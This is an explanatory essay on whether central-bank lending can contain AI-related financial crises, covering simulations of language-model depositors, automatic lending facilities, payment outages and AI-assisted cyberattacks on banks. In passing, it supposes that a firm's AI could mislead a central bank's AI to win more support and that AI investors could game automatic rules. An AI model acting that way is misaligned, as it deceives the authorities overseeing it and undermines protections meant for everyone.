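The credit fund also owns 240 of sound bonds from companies that have nothing to do with AI. It bought its 400 of assets with 40 of its own money and 360 borrowed from banks, which require it to keep its own money at 10 per cent of its assets. After losing 20, the fund has 20 of its own money and 380 of assets, or about 5 per cent. It cannot quickly find a buyer for the data-centre debt, so it sells the sound bonds. At full price, it would have to sell 180 of them to get back to 10 per cent. If selling quickly costs 2 per cent, it has to sell 225, because it loses another 4.5 of its own money on the sales.

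So a loss of 20 on AI debt leads to sales of 225 in other industries. Those sales lower the price of the bonds, and other funds that bought them with borrowed money may have to sell too.

The Bank warns that investors who lose money on shares may cut their borrowing in other markets, including the market for government debt. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that hedge funds' borrowing against British government bonds, known as gilts, had reached a record of almost £100 billion by November of that year. A small number of mostly American-managed funds accounted for most of it, and they had to renew the loans very often. A fund that can borrow £98 against every £100 of gilts needs only £2 of its own money. If its lenders require £4 instead, the same £2 is enough for only £50 of gilts, so the fund has to sell the other £50, even though the British government is no less likely to repay.

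A milder version may already have happened in France. The Bank's market contacts suggest that French government bond yields rose in 2026 partly because hedge funds reduced their borrowing, although political and budget worries were also important. The gilt market kept working normally, and hedge funds' net borrowing against gilts had fallen somewhat since July.

### What lending could halt

A central bank could stop the sale of the 225 by lending against the sound bonds or buying them. The Bank of England bought gilts in autumn 2022, when falling prices forced pension funds that had borrowed against gilts to sell them, which pushed prices down further. It bought £19.3 billion of gilts over 13 working days and had sold them all at a profit by January 2023. The gilts were as safe as before, so the Bank only had to hold them until the forced selling was over.

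In the invented example, the same measure would save the fund 4.5 and might prevent a chain of further sales. But the data centre would still be worth 90 less than it cost. If the central bank also bought the data-centre debt at its full value of 160, it would take over the fund's loss of 20.

While prices are falling, it is hard to tell losses caused by panic from real ones. Suppose data-centre debt falls from 160 to 100 in a panic and eventually repays 140. Panic caused 40 of the loss, and the other 20 was real. Nobody can know this during the panic, because the repayment depends on how much customers will pay for AI over the next several years. Waiting for the market to recover can also add to the real losses. Silicon Valley Bank's bonds would have paid their full face value to anyone who could wait, but chips age, and if a data centre stands half empty for two years, its idle chips lose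 two years of useful life. A central bank that lent against AI debt at boom prices would therefore be betting on AI revenue.

If the losses were large enough to make banks insolvent, somebody would have to give them capital, as the US Treasury did in 2008. The Bank of England notes that governments' debts are still rising relative to their economies, which leaves them less able to respond to a new shock. A sell-off in government bonds would raise a government's borrowing costs just when it needed money for a rescue.

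### Fifteen AI depositors

AI systems could also start a run on a bank whose investments are sound. This has not happened yet, and the evidence comes from simulations. Breeden said in June that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey cited by Euronext, 52 per cent of finance firms already used AI agents for something. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund thinks future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting to the same information at once. He points out in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) that some AI-based funds already change their holdings much faster than traditional ones.

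In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested how language models behave when each makes decisions for one participant in a small simulated financial system. They ran their simulator, FRAIL, with seven models, including versions of GPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Each run used copies of a single model for all the participants.

In the bank-run test, 15 depositors have about 1 each in a bank with cash of 1.125 and long-term assets of 15.075. The assets pay 1.131 per unit if the bank holds them to the end, but 0.85 if it sells them early. A depositor who withdraws gets 1, and one who stays to the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives. In each of 12 rounds, every depositor states a probability of withdrawing, and the simulator draws the outcome from that probability. The depositors can see the bank's balance sheet from the previous round, but cannot talk to each other.

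If nobody withdraws, the bank ends with 18.17 and owes 16.71. Once it runs out of cash, each withdrawal of 1 cancels a debt of 1.11 but forces the bank to sell assets that would have paid 1.33. The bank becomes insolvent when withdrawals pass 8.48, and the remaining depositors then get back about 0.84 each. A depositor who can choose only once should therefore stay unless they think the chance of failure is higher than about 41 per cent.

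FRAIL has two other tests. In one, eight lenders decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose first assets mature in round 4. In the other, 15 backers decide whether to pledge money to a project that needs 14 pledges and refunds everyone if it does not go ahead. Fu and colleagues ran each test with no way to make commitments, and then with three kinds of binding promise. The bank, borrower or founder could pay participants to stay or ask them to sign an unpaid agreement, or the participants could form their own coalition. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 35.

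| Arrangement | Bank survives | Borrower repays everyone | Project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 8 | 6 | 27 |
| Paid promises to stay | 19 | 18 | 34 |
| Unpaid agreements | 25 | 22 | 30 |
| Participants' coalitions | 26 | 20 | 30 |

Without commitments, 77 per cent of the banks and 83 per cent of the borrowers failed. Of the 29 borrowers that failed, 26 failed before their first assets matured. The pledging test had better results because a backer who hesitates does not use up anyone else's money. Coalitions cut the share of deposits withdrawn from 54 to 18 per cent. Paying depositors to stay worked less well, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's debts.

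Some of this improvement came directly from the simulator's rules, which blocked withdrawals by anyone who had made a commitment and made members of a depositors' coalition wait three rounds before leaving. Since the bank could survive withdrawals of 8.48, it was safe once depositors with about 6.5 had committed, however frightened they were. Coalitions reached 6.35 in the first round and averaged 11.9. But the commitments also seem to have reassured other depositors. Those outside a coalition kept reporting a withdrawal probability of about 20 per cent, while in simulations without commitments the figure rose towards 53 per cent.

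FRAIL has no central bank, so it cannot show whether offering emergency loans would have prevented a panic. But in its bank-run test, the bank would have had to borrow 13.875 against assets that would later pay 17.05 in order to pay all 15 depositors in full. The high failure rate was therefore a liquidity problem, and a central bank that lent early enough could have prevented every failure in that test without losing money.

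The failure rates are weak evidence of how real banks would fare. Fu and colleagues chose figures that put the bank close to the point between survival and failure, and they do not present the results as a forecast. When they gave the bank more cash and better assets, it still failed in 17 of 20 runs, but they tried only four models in that test. Results also differed greatly between models: the bank survived all five runs with one DeepSeek model and failed every run with four others. A real market would contain a mixture of models, people and firms with different aims.

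Asking agents for probabilities may also have made runs more likely. If every depositor reported a 7 per cent chance of withdrawing in each round, about 8.7 of the 15 would have left by the end, enough to break the bank, even though nobody had become more worried. But the reported probabilities rose towards 53 per cent, which suggests that the agents did become more worried, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Fu and colleagues propose a version in which agents choose whether to withdraw, but have not yet run it.

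### Depositors who read one another's posts

The FRAIL agents could react only to the bank's figures, whereas the simulated depositors in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) could read each other's messages. Rajan and Ruaño modelled three banks with 50 depositors each, based on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic (which failed seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank) and a safer regional bank. In each round, a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini, decided whether each depositor would withdraw, and could write a post for that depositor's contacts to read in the next round. Rajan and Ruaño based the pattern of contacts on Twitter activity in March 2023.

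The study ran 4,900 simulations, 20 for each of 245 combinations of settings. The table shows how often First Republic failed with different links between depositors switched on.

| Links switched on | Runs in which First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| News of Silicon Valley Bank's trouble only | 5% |
| Contacts among a bank's own depositors only | 5% |
| Depositors linked to both banks only | 20% |
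| Both kinds of depositor link | 65% |
| Both kinds of link, plus news | 85% |

Links that did little harm separately were dangerous together, probably because people connected to both banks brought the fear across and their contacts spread it. Rajan and Ruaño also report a tipping point at 0.10 on their scale for how strongly news spreads from one bank to another, with First Republic usually surviving below it and usually failing above it. Their own figures make the exact location doubtful, because First Republic failed in 65 per cent of simulation runs with no news at all and in only 35 to 55 per cent at 0.15.

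In the language-model simulation, 81.3 per cent of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 34.5 per cent of insured ones. This fits the theory that a guarantee removes most of the reason to withdraw. But in their instructions, Rajan and Ruaño told uninsured depositors that they would probably lose most or all of their money if the bank failed, and told depositors that they were more likely to withdraw if their neighbours were worried. They also scripted part of Silicon Valley Bank's decline. The main language-model results come from a single run of the simulation.

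The language model stands in for human depositors, so the experiment is not direct evidence about AI agents that manage money. Rajan and Ruaño got much the same pattern when they replaced the model with a simple formula, which makes the finding about links more convincing but also means it has little to do with how language models behave. The finding would matter for AI if agents from different firms read the same news feeds or watched each other's trades, because they would then be linked much as these depositors were.

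### Why AI might make a crisis faster

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that AI will shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. As in a bank run, those who get out first lose less, and AI can recognize this and act on it faster than a person can.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, put this into a model. Each investor chooses to run or stay. Staying costs c and brings in b if there is no crisis. The strength of the system is the share of investors who would have to run to break it. An AI investor who runs always gets out, while a human who tries to run succeeds only with probability p. If μ is the share of investors that are AI, a crisis happens whenever the system's strength is below

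θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

Suppose that c/b is 0.4 and that humans get out half the time. The cut-off is 0.20 with no AI investors, 0.30 when half the investors are AIs, and 0.40 when all of them are. A system that breaks when a quarter of its investors run would be safe in the first case and have a crisis in the second, even though its assets are the same.

The increase comes entirely from AI investors getting out more reliably, so any technology that helped people sell faster would have the same effect. If humans already get out 95 per cent of the time, replacing them all with AI raises the cut-off only from 0.38 to 0.40. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors ran within a day without AI agents. AI may therefore add less to the danger of a bank run than to the danger in markets where people are still slow.

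The model also shows that if AI gives each investor a more accurate private estimate of the financial system's strength, crises become no more frequent, but investors either all stay or all run. If the AI systems learn from the same data, their estimates become more alike, and the model can again have two outcomes for the same financial system, as in Rochet and Vives when a central bank makes a very precise public statement.

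Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI to calm markets on most days. When AI investors decide that a shock is minor, they buy what others are selling and the shock fades. This could make markets look safer than they are, because small disturbances would become milder while rare crises became worse. Their estimate of minutes or hours is a judgement, since nobody has yet observed a crisis among AI investors.

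### Lending that starts automatically

A central bank cannot spend a weekend examining a borrower in a crisis that lasts an hour. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, propose that central banks commit in advance to lend automatically when market indicators reach certain levels. The loans could go to banks and perhaps to other firms with a large role in important markets. To protect itself, the central bank would decide beforehand which collateral to accept and how far below its market value to lend, a reduction known as a haircut.

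A central bank's promise to step in might itself do much to stop a panic. An AI investor that could rely on the bank to act after a fall of 10 per cent would have no reason to plan for a fall of 30 per cent. Bagehot wanted the Bank of England to announce its policy in advance for a similar reason, and AI investors may be better than Victorian merchants at factoring in such an announcement.

But a central bank cannot tell from a bond's price alone why it fell. Suppose it promises to lend 80 against a certain bond, normally worth 100, whenever the price drops below 85. If panic caused the drop, the price recovers and the loan is safe. If the company behind the bond has lost its main customer and the bond is now worth only 60, the central bank still lends 80, and it loses 20 if the borrower then fails. Lending only 60, a haircut of 40, would prevent that loss, but a fund that had borrowed 90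 against the bond could then replace only 60 of it and would have to sell anyway.

Danielsson and Uthemann do not discuss how to judge solvency in time, but supervisors could judge it in advance by keeping a list of firms allowed to use the facility and removing those that became too weak. Such a list would have excluded most of the failing banks in Schwartz's study. The central bank could lend automatically only against government bonds and only overnight, and leave people to decide in the morning whether to renew the loans. Borrowers would also have to place their collateral with the central bank beforehand. Silicon Valley Bank could not turn its assets into cash or collateral quickly enough, as Rajan and Ruaño note from the Federal Reserve's review of the failure.

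These precautions work best for government bonds and worst for AI debt, whose value can fall after one disappointing product. They also do not stop firms that expect a loan from taking more risk, which was Hankey's complaint in the 1870s. An AI investor could also learn to exploit automatic rules, for example by buying a bond just before its price reaches the level that triggers support.

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest a second kind of facility, in which the central bank's AI would choose the response. It would query private firms' AI systems about how they would react to various measures, repeat the queries as the answers changed, and then carry out the best measure, with or without human supervision. This facility could take account of more than a price. But a firm might benefit from misleading answers by its AI, especially if the answers affected how much support the firm received.

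### Stopping the market instead

A halt in trading would give people time to think. American exchanges already stop share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent in a day, and did so four times in March 2020. Breeden described similar safeguards for AI as something to explore, such as circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and the German central bank to find out which features of AI agents make them act as a herd.

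A halt suits the case Breeden described, in which the models are faulty but the assets are sound. Engineers could switch off the models, and prices should recover without any loan. A halt is less useful when firms owe money. If a fund has to repay a lender at four o'clock, closing the market at three prevents it from selling assets to raise the cash, but the debt is still due. The central bank would then have to lend during the halt, but unlike an automatic facility, it would have a few hours to assess the borrower.

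Investors who expect a trading halt may also sell earlier to avoid being trapped. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI could do this better than the simple trading programs that earlier halts contained, and could move its selling to markets still open. Banks can similarly stop withdrawals, as many American banks once did, but firms today could not pay wages or bills from a closed bank.

### The four conditions

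The table applies the four conditions for a rescue with money to both triggers. The first trigger has two columns because a fall in the value of AI investments produces real losses as well as forced sales.

| Condition | Forced sales after a fall in AI investments | AI investments that will never pay | AI agents running on a sound bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations drive the damage | Mostly | No | Yes |
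| The rescuer can create what people are running for | Yes, in its own currency | No, the projects lack customers | Yes, in its own currency |
| The assets keep their value | Yes, for sound bonds | No | Yes |
| Help can arrive in time | Probably, within days | No loan is early enough | Only if arranged beforehand |

The currency matters because the largest AI companies are American and much of their debt is in dollars. The Bank of England would have to borrow dollars from the Federal Reserve. It has a standing arrangement with the Fed for this, as do the central banks of the euro area, Japan, Canada and Switzerland. Other countries would have to use their reserves or ask for help.

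The two triggers could also occur together. AI agents would read about a developer's failure within seconds and might withdraw money from every bank that had lent to the industry. Some of those banks would be sound and others would have real losses, but an automatic facility would lend to all of them on the same terms. The central bank would find out afterwards which loans had stopped a panic and which had funded withdrawals from an insolvent bank.

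## What can money do when software, data or payments fail?

An AI system could cause a banking emergency even if nobody doubted the bank's investments. A fault in software it wrote, or an attack it helped carry out, might stop a bank from sending payments or corrupt its records. The clearest precedent came before modern AI, on 21 November 1985, when a computer fault led the Federal Reserve to make what was then its largest loan to a single bank, the Bank of New York. This is the exception Goodhart allowed, because the bank was so plainly solvent.

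### A night at the Bank of New York

The Bank of New York was one of four institutions that settled most trades in US government bonds for the big Wall Street brokers. *Discount Window Lending* (Ennis and Price, 2015) explains that when a broker sold a bond, the bank received it through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's electronic transfer system. At the same moment, the Fed took the price from the bank's account and paid the seller. The bank then sent the bond to the buyer and got the price back. Its account often fell below zero during the day, but normally only briefly.

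On Wednesday 20 November the bank handled a record number of transfers. Its newly installed software had a flaw that made it fail at 32,000 transactions, and the failure damaged the database that showed where each bond should go. On Thursday the bonds kept arriving and the Fed kept paying the sellers, but the bank could not send the bonds on, so buyers did not pay it.

Early that morning the bank had told the New York Fed only that it was still finishing Wednesday's work. The Fed heard about a software problem at around 11.30 a.m. and learned in the afternoon that the bank could not deliver bonds. By 2.15 p.m. the overdraft had passed $20 billion. At 8.30 p.m. the bank was processing only a few trades and its overdraft was nearly $30 billion. The Fed kept Fedwire open into the early hours so that the bank could deliver more bonds and look for other lenders, who supplied $700 million after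 midnight. When the system closed at 2.15 a.m., the Fed lent the bank $22.6 billion, about one and a half times the bank's total assets. The bank had miscalculated what it needed and overdrew its account by another $1 billion.

The software was still not fully working on Friday morning, and by 11 o'clock the bank had run up a new overdraft of $2 billion. The New York Fed then stopped accepting bonds on the bank's behalf for about an hour and a half. Later that day the bank solved the problem and repaid the loan.

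### The bill for one night

One night's interest on $22.6 billion at 7.5 per cent a year is about $4.7 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank 'Glitch'* put the interest at $5 million. The Fed's rate was 0.54 percentage points below the rate at which banks were lending to each other that day, which saved the bank about $340,000. Volcker (1985), then the Fed's chairman, told Congress that the bank's other dealings with the Fed had happened to cancel out this saving. The bank also had to finance about $25 billion of bonds overnight without earning interest on them.

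Volcker suggested that a penalty rate might suit such cases, and the Federal Reserve Board adopted one in May 1986. The Fed would charge its highest rate on an unusually large loan caused by a major operating problem at the borrower, unless the problem was clearly beyond the borrower's control. At the end of 1986 the highest rate was 7.5 per cent and the basic rate was 5.5 per cent. On a loan as large as the one in 1985, the difference would be about $1.3 million a night. That is probably too little to persuade a big bank to build a second computer system, though the extra interest would add up during a long repair.

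Ennis and Price worry about the brokers' incentives as well as the bank's. A broker who expects the Fed to step in has little reason to pay more for a reliable clearing bank, so the bank gains less from testing its software or running a backup site. They also question whether the Fed needed to intervene. They argue that everyone in the payment system deals with someone else under a contract and can allow for the risk of a failure, much as a carmaker can allow for late deliveries from a supplier.

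Volcker told Congress that if the Fed had refused to lend, other firms would have run short of cash and other banks would have needed loans instead. Friday's stoppage gives a little support to his view. The New York Fed's president said it made some other firms less willing and less able to transfer bonds among themselves, even though it lasted only an hour and a half and few people knew of it for the first hour. A refusal on Thursday would have affected far more trades.

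### Why the loan worked

The repair took about a day, and the Fed knew the Bank of New York to be sound. The Fed also already had the collateral, because the undelivered bonds had come in through its own system, so nobody had to find them or argue about their value. Lacker (2003) reports in *Payment System Disruptions and the Federal Reserve Following September 11, 2001* that the bank pledged all its own assets as well, and that the New York Fed put the book value of all the collateral at $36 billion.

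Earlier the same year, savings banks in Ohio needed emergency loans from the Fed before their collateral was ready. According to Federal Reserve History, the failure of one of them, Home State, threatened the private fund that insured about 70 others, and depositors ran. Many of these savings banks had apparently never arranged to borrow from the Fed, and their main assets were mortgages, which somebody had to inspect one by one. The Fed sent 200 employees from around the country and set up temporary warehouses at the banks to hold the loan papers. Arranging the loans still took about a week, and by then the governor had closed all the banks. Most were sound and later reopened.

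The Bank of New York's failure met three of the four conditions for a rescue with money. The Fed could create the dollars that sellers were owed, the bonds kept their value, and the loan arrived before the day's accounts closed. The failure did not meet the fourth condition because expectations had not caused the damage, and restoring confidence would not repair the bank's database. The loan could not end the emergency by itself, but it kept everyone else paid until the bank could deliver bonds again.

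### If the repair takes weeks

In an example from *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2022), one bank can receive payments but not send them, and another bank needs to borrow as a result. Bank 1 normally pays 100 each to Banks 2 and 3. Those two banks each pay 100 to Bank 4, which pays 200 to Bank 1. When Bank 3 can't send payments, Bank 4 receives only 100. It adds the 50 it holds in reserve and is still 50 short. Nobody has lost any money, because the missing 100 is in Bank 3's account. A loan of 50 lets Bank 4 pay Bank 1 in full while it waits for Bank 3's payment.

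Suppose the same payments fall due every day and the fault lasts for ten working days. Bank 4 will have borrowed 950, and Bank 3 will owe it 1,000. The loan to Bank 4 is still safe, since Bank 3 has the money it owes. But Bank 3's customers will have been unable to pay anyone for two weeks, and those who can switch banks will. The fault could therefore ruin Bank 3, even though only Bank 4 was short of cash.

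When a repair takes more than a few days, people want a working service as well as money, and the rescuer can create only the money. The bond market had the same problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which damaged offices and telephone lines across lower Manhattan. Failures to deliver government bonds rose from $1.7 billion a day to $190 billion a day in the week ending 19 September, according to Lacker. The Fed had supplied record sums of money by then, but bonds stuck in disabled systems still could not be delivered.

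### If the records may be false

The damaged database in 1985 did less harm than it could have because the Fed had its own record of the bonds it had delivered. An attacker who altered a bank's records of loans and deposits could do more harm. In the example, the central bank's loan of 950 to Bank 4 is safe only while everyone agrees that Bank 3 owes Bank 4 the full 1,000. If Bank 3's files show a debt of 600, the central bank may have lent 950 against a claim worth 600. The condition that assets keep their value may still hold, but nobody can check, so a careful lender has to assume it does not. A loan to Bank 3 would not help, because Bank 3 no longer knows whom to pay.

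Missing records can also cause this kind of trouble. Dealers had agreed trades worth about $580 billion on the morning of 11 September 2001 when the planes struck. For many of these trades, the organisations that settled them had a record from only one side, and staff spent weeks matching the records.

The remedy is a clean copy of the data, stored where an attacker cannot reach it. *Cyber Runs* (Duffie and Younger, 2019) mentions Sheltered Harbor, an industry project that protects such data for American banks. At the time, the project covered about 70 per cent of deposit accounts. Banks would have had to rely on their own backups for the other 30 per cent.

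### If many banks fail at once

A central bank can create money for a hundred banks as easily as for one. In September 2001 several New York banks could receive payments but not send them, and the Bank of New York was at one point reportedly $100 billion behind. Banks waiting for those payments ran short of money, and this time the Fed lent mostly to them. Its discount-window loans rose from an average of about $200 million to $37 billion on the first night. On the second day it supplied $38 billion through the bond market and about $50 billion in overnight credit. Banks gained another $23 billion because the Fed had credited them for cheques that it could not yet collect while aircraft were grounded. By Friday hardly any bank needed an overnight loan.

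Lacker thinks it was lucky that the banks were healthy. The Fed lets most banks overdraw their accounts during the day, so by evening it has already lent to any bank that is short, sound or not. If many banks had been weak, perhaps because they had also lost money on AI financing, the Fed would have had a few hours to decide which overdrafts to turn into loans.

When software, data or payments fail, a rescue is most likely to fall short because help arrives too late. The Ohio rescue took 200 people about a week, and the institutions were small and local, with intact records. In a wider failure, banks that had pledged collateral beforehand could borrow the same night, but the others would have to wait for examiners. All of them might also be waiting for the same engineers.

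### Cyber runs

Depositors may also run from a bank because they fear a computer attack. In June 2014 depositors ran on First Investment Bank, the largest Bulgarian-owned bank, after emails spread a false claim that it was short of cash. People had some reason to be nervous, because another Bulgarian bank was already in trouble. Duffie and Younger, who cite this case, ask what would happen if a serious attack on one big American bank made companies and funds withdraw from others. A company that needs its deposits to pay wages on Friday may leave a bank it considers solvent because it fears being locked out, or because it expects other large depositors to leave, as in models of ordinary runs.

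Duffie and Younger examined twelve of the largest American banks, using figures from the third quarter of 2018. Younger worked for JPMorgan Chase, one of the twelve. Together the banks owed more than $2.8 trillion in deposits to companies, funds and other institutions. For every $100 of these deposits, they held about $25 in reserves at the Fed, which they could pay out at once, and about $53 in bonds that were easy to sell. The banks that mainly hold securities for others, including the Bank of New York's successor, held less, with about $17 in reserves and $50 in reserves and bonds combined.

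American rules at the time required large banks to be able to survive a month of withdrawals under stress, which for an average large bank meant losing 24 per cent of such deposits. Duffie and Younger also tested withdrawals of 50 and 75 per cent, most of them in the first days. Their average bank had enough cash for the 50 per cent run. In the 75 per cent run it fell somewhat short because it could not sell its bonds quickly enough, but it could have borrowed against them from other lenders or the Fed. Duffie and Younger call their assumptions crude, and the figures are now eight years old. A custody bank with liquid assets of 50 could not meet withdrawals of 75 on its own, however much time it had.

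Payments can slow down even if every bank has enough cash. Five banks started more than 60 per cent of the payments in the network that handles American wages and bills. If one of them stopped sending payments, other banks would not know when they would be paid and might hold back their own payments to be safe, as some did in September 2001. Each delay gives the next bank a reason to wait. Large depositors could move their money into funds that hold government debt, but those funds have no direct connection to the payment system and could not easily handle a payroll.

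A promise to lend also reassures depositors less here than in an ordinary panic. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, depositors stay if they know the bank will have the money. That knowledge doesn't reassure a depositor who fears a lockout, because the bank may have the money but be unable to send it. Deposit insurance has the same weakness if it guarantees the balance but not when the customer can use it. The central bank may therefore have to make loans that it would only have had to promise in an ordinary run.

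Duffie and Younger propose an "emergency payment node", a bank that would hold only deposits at the Fed and open only in a crisis, to carry payments between banks, securities dealers and large funds. It would be expensive to keep ready, and every test would give attackers a chance to get in. It could also make a run worse, because frightened depositors would want to move their money there. Duffie and Younger would discourage this by paying no interest, limiting opening balances and closing the node as soon as the crisis ended.

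### How far a halt spreads

Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Lee estimated in 2021 what would happen if one of the five largest American banks could not send payments for a day. According to Kotidis and Schreft's summary, the halt would affect almost 40 per cent of the other banks' assets. That figure measures how widely the shortage of payments would be felt, not how much money would be lost. An attacker who chose the day with the most payments could make the effect 38 per cent larger. On average, a halt at 24 small banks, each with less than $10 billion of assets, could also leave one of the five largest short of cash.

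Those results come from a simulation. Kotidis and Schreft studied a real attack on a company that provided technology to more than 50 American banks and other institutions. They do not name the company or give the date. The company took its servers offline when it discovered the attack, and its customers lost their usual way of sending payments through Fedwire. The customers had backup methods, but these were slow and most banks did not switch quickly.

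Kotidis and Schreft compared the affected banks with others that paid the same recipients on the same day.

| Effect on banks that used the provider | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of payments sent, first day | −36% |
| Value of payments sent, first day | −50.7% |
| Value on the first day, leaving out payments after normal hours | about −61% |
| Value of payments sent, whole period | −26.5% |
| Money held in their accounts at the Fed, whole period | about +18% |

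The affected banks piled up money, as Bank 3 did. Banks that relied on them for incoming payments received less, and those with a typical above-average exposure saw these payments fall by about 13 per cent on the first day. They still made their own payments at the normal rate. The largest used their reserves, other large banks borrowed from lenders in the market, and some small banks borrowed from the Fed.

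The Fed helped in two ways, and the effect of extending Fedwire's hours is the easier to measure. The Fed kept Fedwire open late when the affected banks asked, and they used the time to send a few large payments. On the first day, this seems to have reduced the fall in the value of payments by about ten percentage points. The true effect may be smaller, because without the extra time the banks might have hurried to send those payments before the deadline. The extensions made little difference on later days.

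Emergency loans went to fewer banks. For a small bank with low reserves, a typical increase in exposure raised the chance of borrowing from the Fed on the first day by about 0.75 percentage points. Kotidis and Schreft conclude that the Fed's support and the banks' own efforts together stopped the trouble from spreading. That is plausible, but they could not observe the same attack without the loans. Even a few loans may have mattered a great deal to the banks that got them, and knowing the Fed would lend may have made other banks willing to keep making payments.

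The attack was also small. The affected banks normally sent 0.6 per cent of the value passing through Fedwire, so halving their payments cut the total by about 0.3 per cent. Kotidis and Schreft estimate that the same disruption at one of the most active large banks would have cut it by about 7 per cent. They also warn that if news of an attack gets out, market lenders may refuse to lend to the affected banks, and more of those banks would then need to borrow from the Fed.

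### After Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and work out how to exploit them, and released it only to selected partners. In *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) assess what such models mean for banks. They work at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed 68.6 per cent of expert-level tasks, more than any earlier model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 71.4 per cent a few weeks later, so restricting Mythos Preview did not keep the ability rare for long.

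Reports of critical software flaws averaged about seven a day from 2018 to 2021 and ten a day from 2022 to 2025, then rose to almost 20 a day in the weeks after 1 April 2026. The long-term increase is partly because there is more software and more people are examining it. Aldasoro and colleagues expect the new AI models to help both attackers and defenders, but to help attackers more, because an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to protect every system all the time.

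Finding flaws faster makes two of the changes to the 1985 story more likely. Banks share software and suppliers, so a flaw in one widely used product could expose many of them on the same day. A rush of discoveries could also cause outages even where no attacker succeeds, as firms switch systems off to fix them. The technology provider's customers lost their connection when it shut down its own servers. But the same models can speed up repairs. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed about six times as many security flaws per month after the announcement as before it. However, a fix protects a bank only once someone has installed it, and banks have a lot of old software and too few people to update it.

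Aldasoro and colleagues propose remedies other than lending. They want defenders to get access to new models before attackers do, and banks to find and fix flaws in their own systems, including old programs and code from outside suppliers. A bank that finds a flaw in shared software pays for the search, but every other user benefits. Banks may therefore search too little, which is a reason for authorities to organise joint searches and the sharing of results. Regulators should also supervise important suppliers more closely and rehearse attacks that come through those suppliers with less time to respond. In May 2026, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors promised to share more information and map the risks that AI models create for financial firms. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand called for faster fixes.

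These measures aim to prevent a failure or shorten the repair, which no loan can do. Some attacks will still succeed, so central banks could also have small banks pledge collateral in advance, which the Ohio savings banks had not done, and practise keeping payment systems open late. Both are easier to arrange before an attack than during one.

### What the extra time is worth

A loan to a bank with broken systems gives engineers time to repair them, so its value depends on how likely the repair is to succeed. Suppose a bank needs to borrow 20 for a few days while engineers rebuild its records. If they succeed, the bank repays the loan, and its customers and other banks avoid losses of 6. If they fail, the bank closes, those losses happen anyway, and the central bank gets back only 15. The loan therefore gains 6 if the repair succeeds and loses 5 if it fails, so it is worth making if the chance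 of success is above about 45 per cent. At 90 per cent the expected gain is 4.9, and at 50 per cent it is only 0.5. Better collateral would protect the central bank, but the loss of 5 would then fall on the failed bank's other creditors.

The time gained by the loan may be useful even if the repair fails. If customers can move their payments to other banks during those few days, the losses from the closure might be 2 instead of 6. A failed repair then costs 1 overall, so the loan is worth making if the chance of success is above about 14 per cent. This is a good reason to spend the first day of a loan opening other payment routes as well as repairing the broken one.

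During an outage, someone has to estimate how likely a repair is, and the people who know most about it usually work for the bank that is asking for the money. On the afternoon of 21 November 1985, with its overdraft above $20 billion, the Bank of New York expected its systems to be running again between six and seven that evening, but they were still not fully working at eleven the next morning.

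## Which AI harms can no balance sheet reverse?

The Fed's loan to the Bank of New York in 1985 gave engineers time to finish a repair. In March 2020 central banks lent and bought assets on a far larger scale, in an emergency that engineers could not fix. They ended a financial panic within weeks, but the virus that had caused it kept spreading.

### The rush for cash in March 2020

As Covid-19 spread in late February 2020, investors sold shares and bought government bonds, as they usually do in bad times. In mid-March they began selling the bonds too, because they wanted cash. The Financial Stability Board's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020) calls this the "dash for cash" and dates it to 11–23 March. Foreign holders alone sold almost $300 billion of US government debt that month. The dealers who normally buy such bonds had little room for more. The gap between their buying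 and selling prices grew about thirteenfold, according to Logan, who ran the New York Fed's trading desk (*The Federal Reserve's Recent Actions to Support the Flow of Credit*, 2020).

Part of this was a run. Many companies repay short-term debt by selling new debt. Logan describes investors who refused to lend even to healthy companies because they feared nobody else would lend when the debt fell due.

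The Federal Reserve's *Part 2* (2020), the monetary policy section of a report to Congress in June, lists what the Fed did.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Government bonds bought, mid-March to June | $1.6 trillion |
| Mortgage-backed securities bought, mid-March to June | $719 billion |
| Short-term loans against securities, at the peak on 17 March | $496 billion |
| Dollars supplied to foreign central banks, early June | $447 billion |
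| Discount-window loans to banks, at the peak in late March | $51 billion |

Promises contributed to the recovery. The extra interest that companies paid on their bonds began to fall on 23 March, when the Fed announced that it would buy corporate bonds, although it bought none in the market until 12 May. Logan thinks the Fed's open-ended commitment to buy government and mortgage bonds calmed a "potentially self-fulfilling fear". The Financial Stability Board agrees that announcements mattered, but doubts that they explain the whole recovery, because central banks also bought a great deal. The assets of the main rich-country central banks grew by $7 trillion in eight months, compared with about $3 trillion in the year after Lehman failed.

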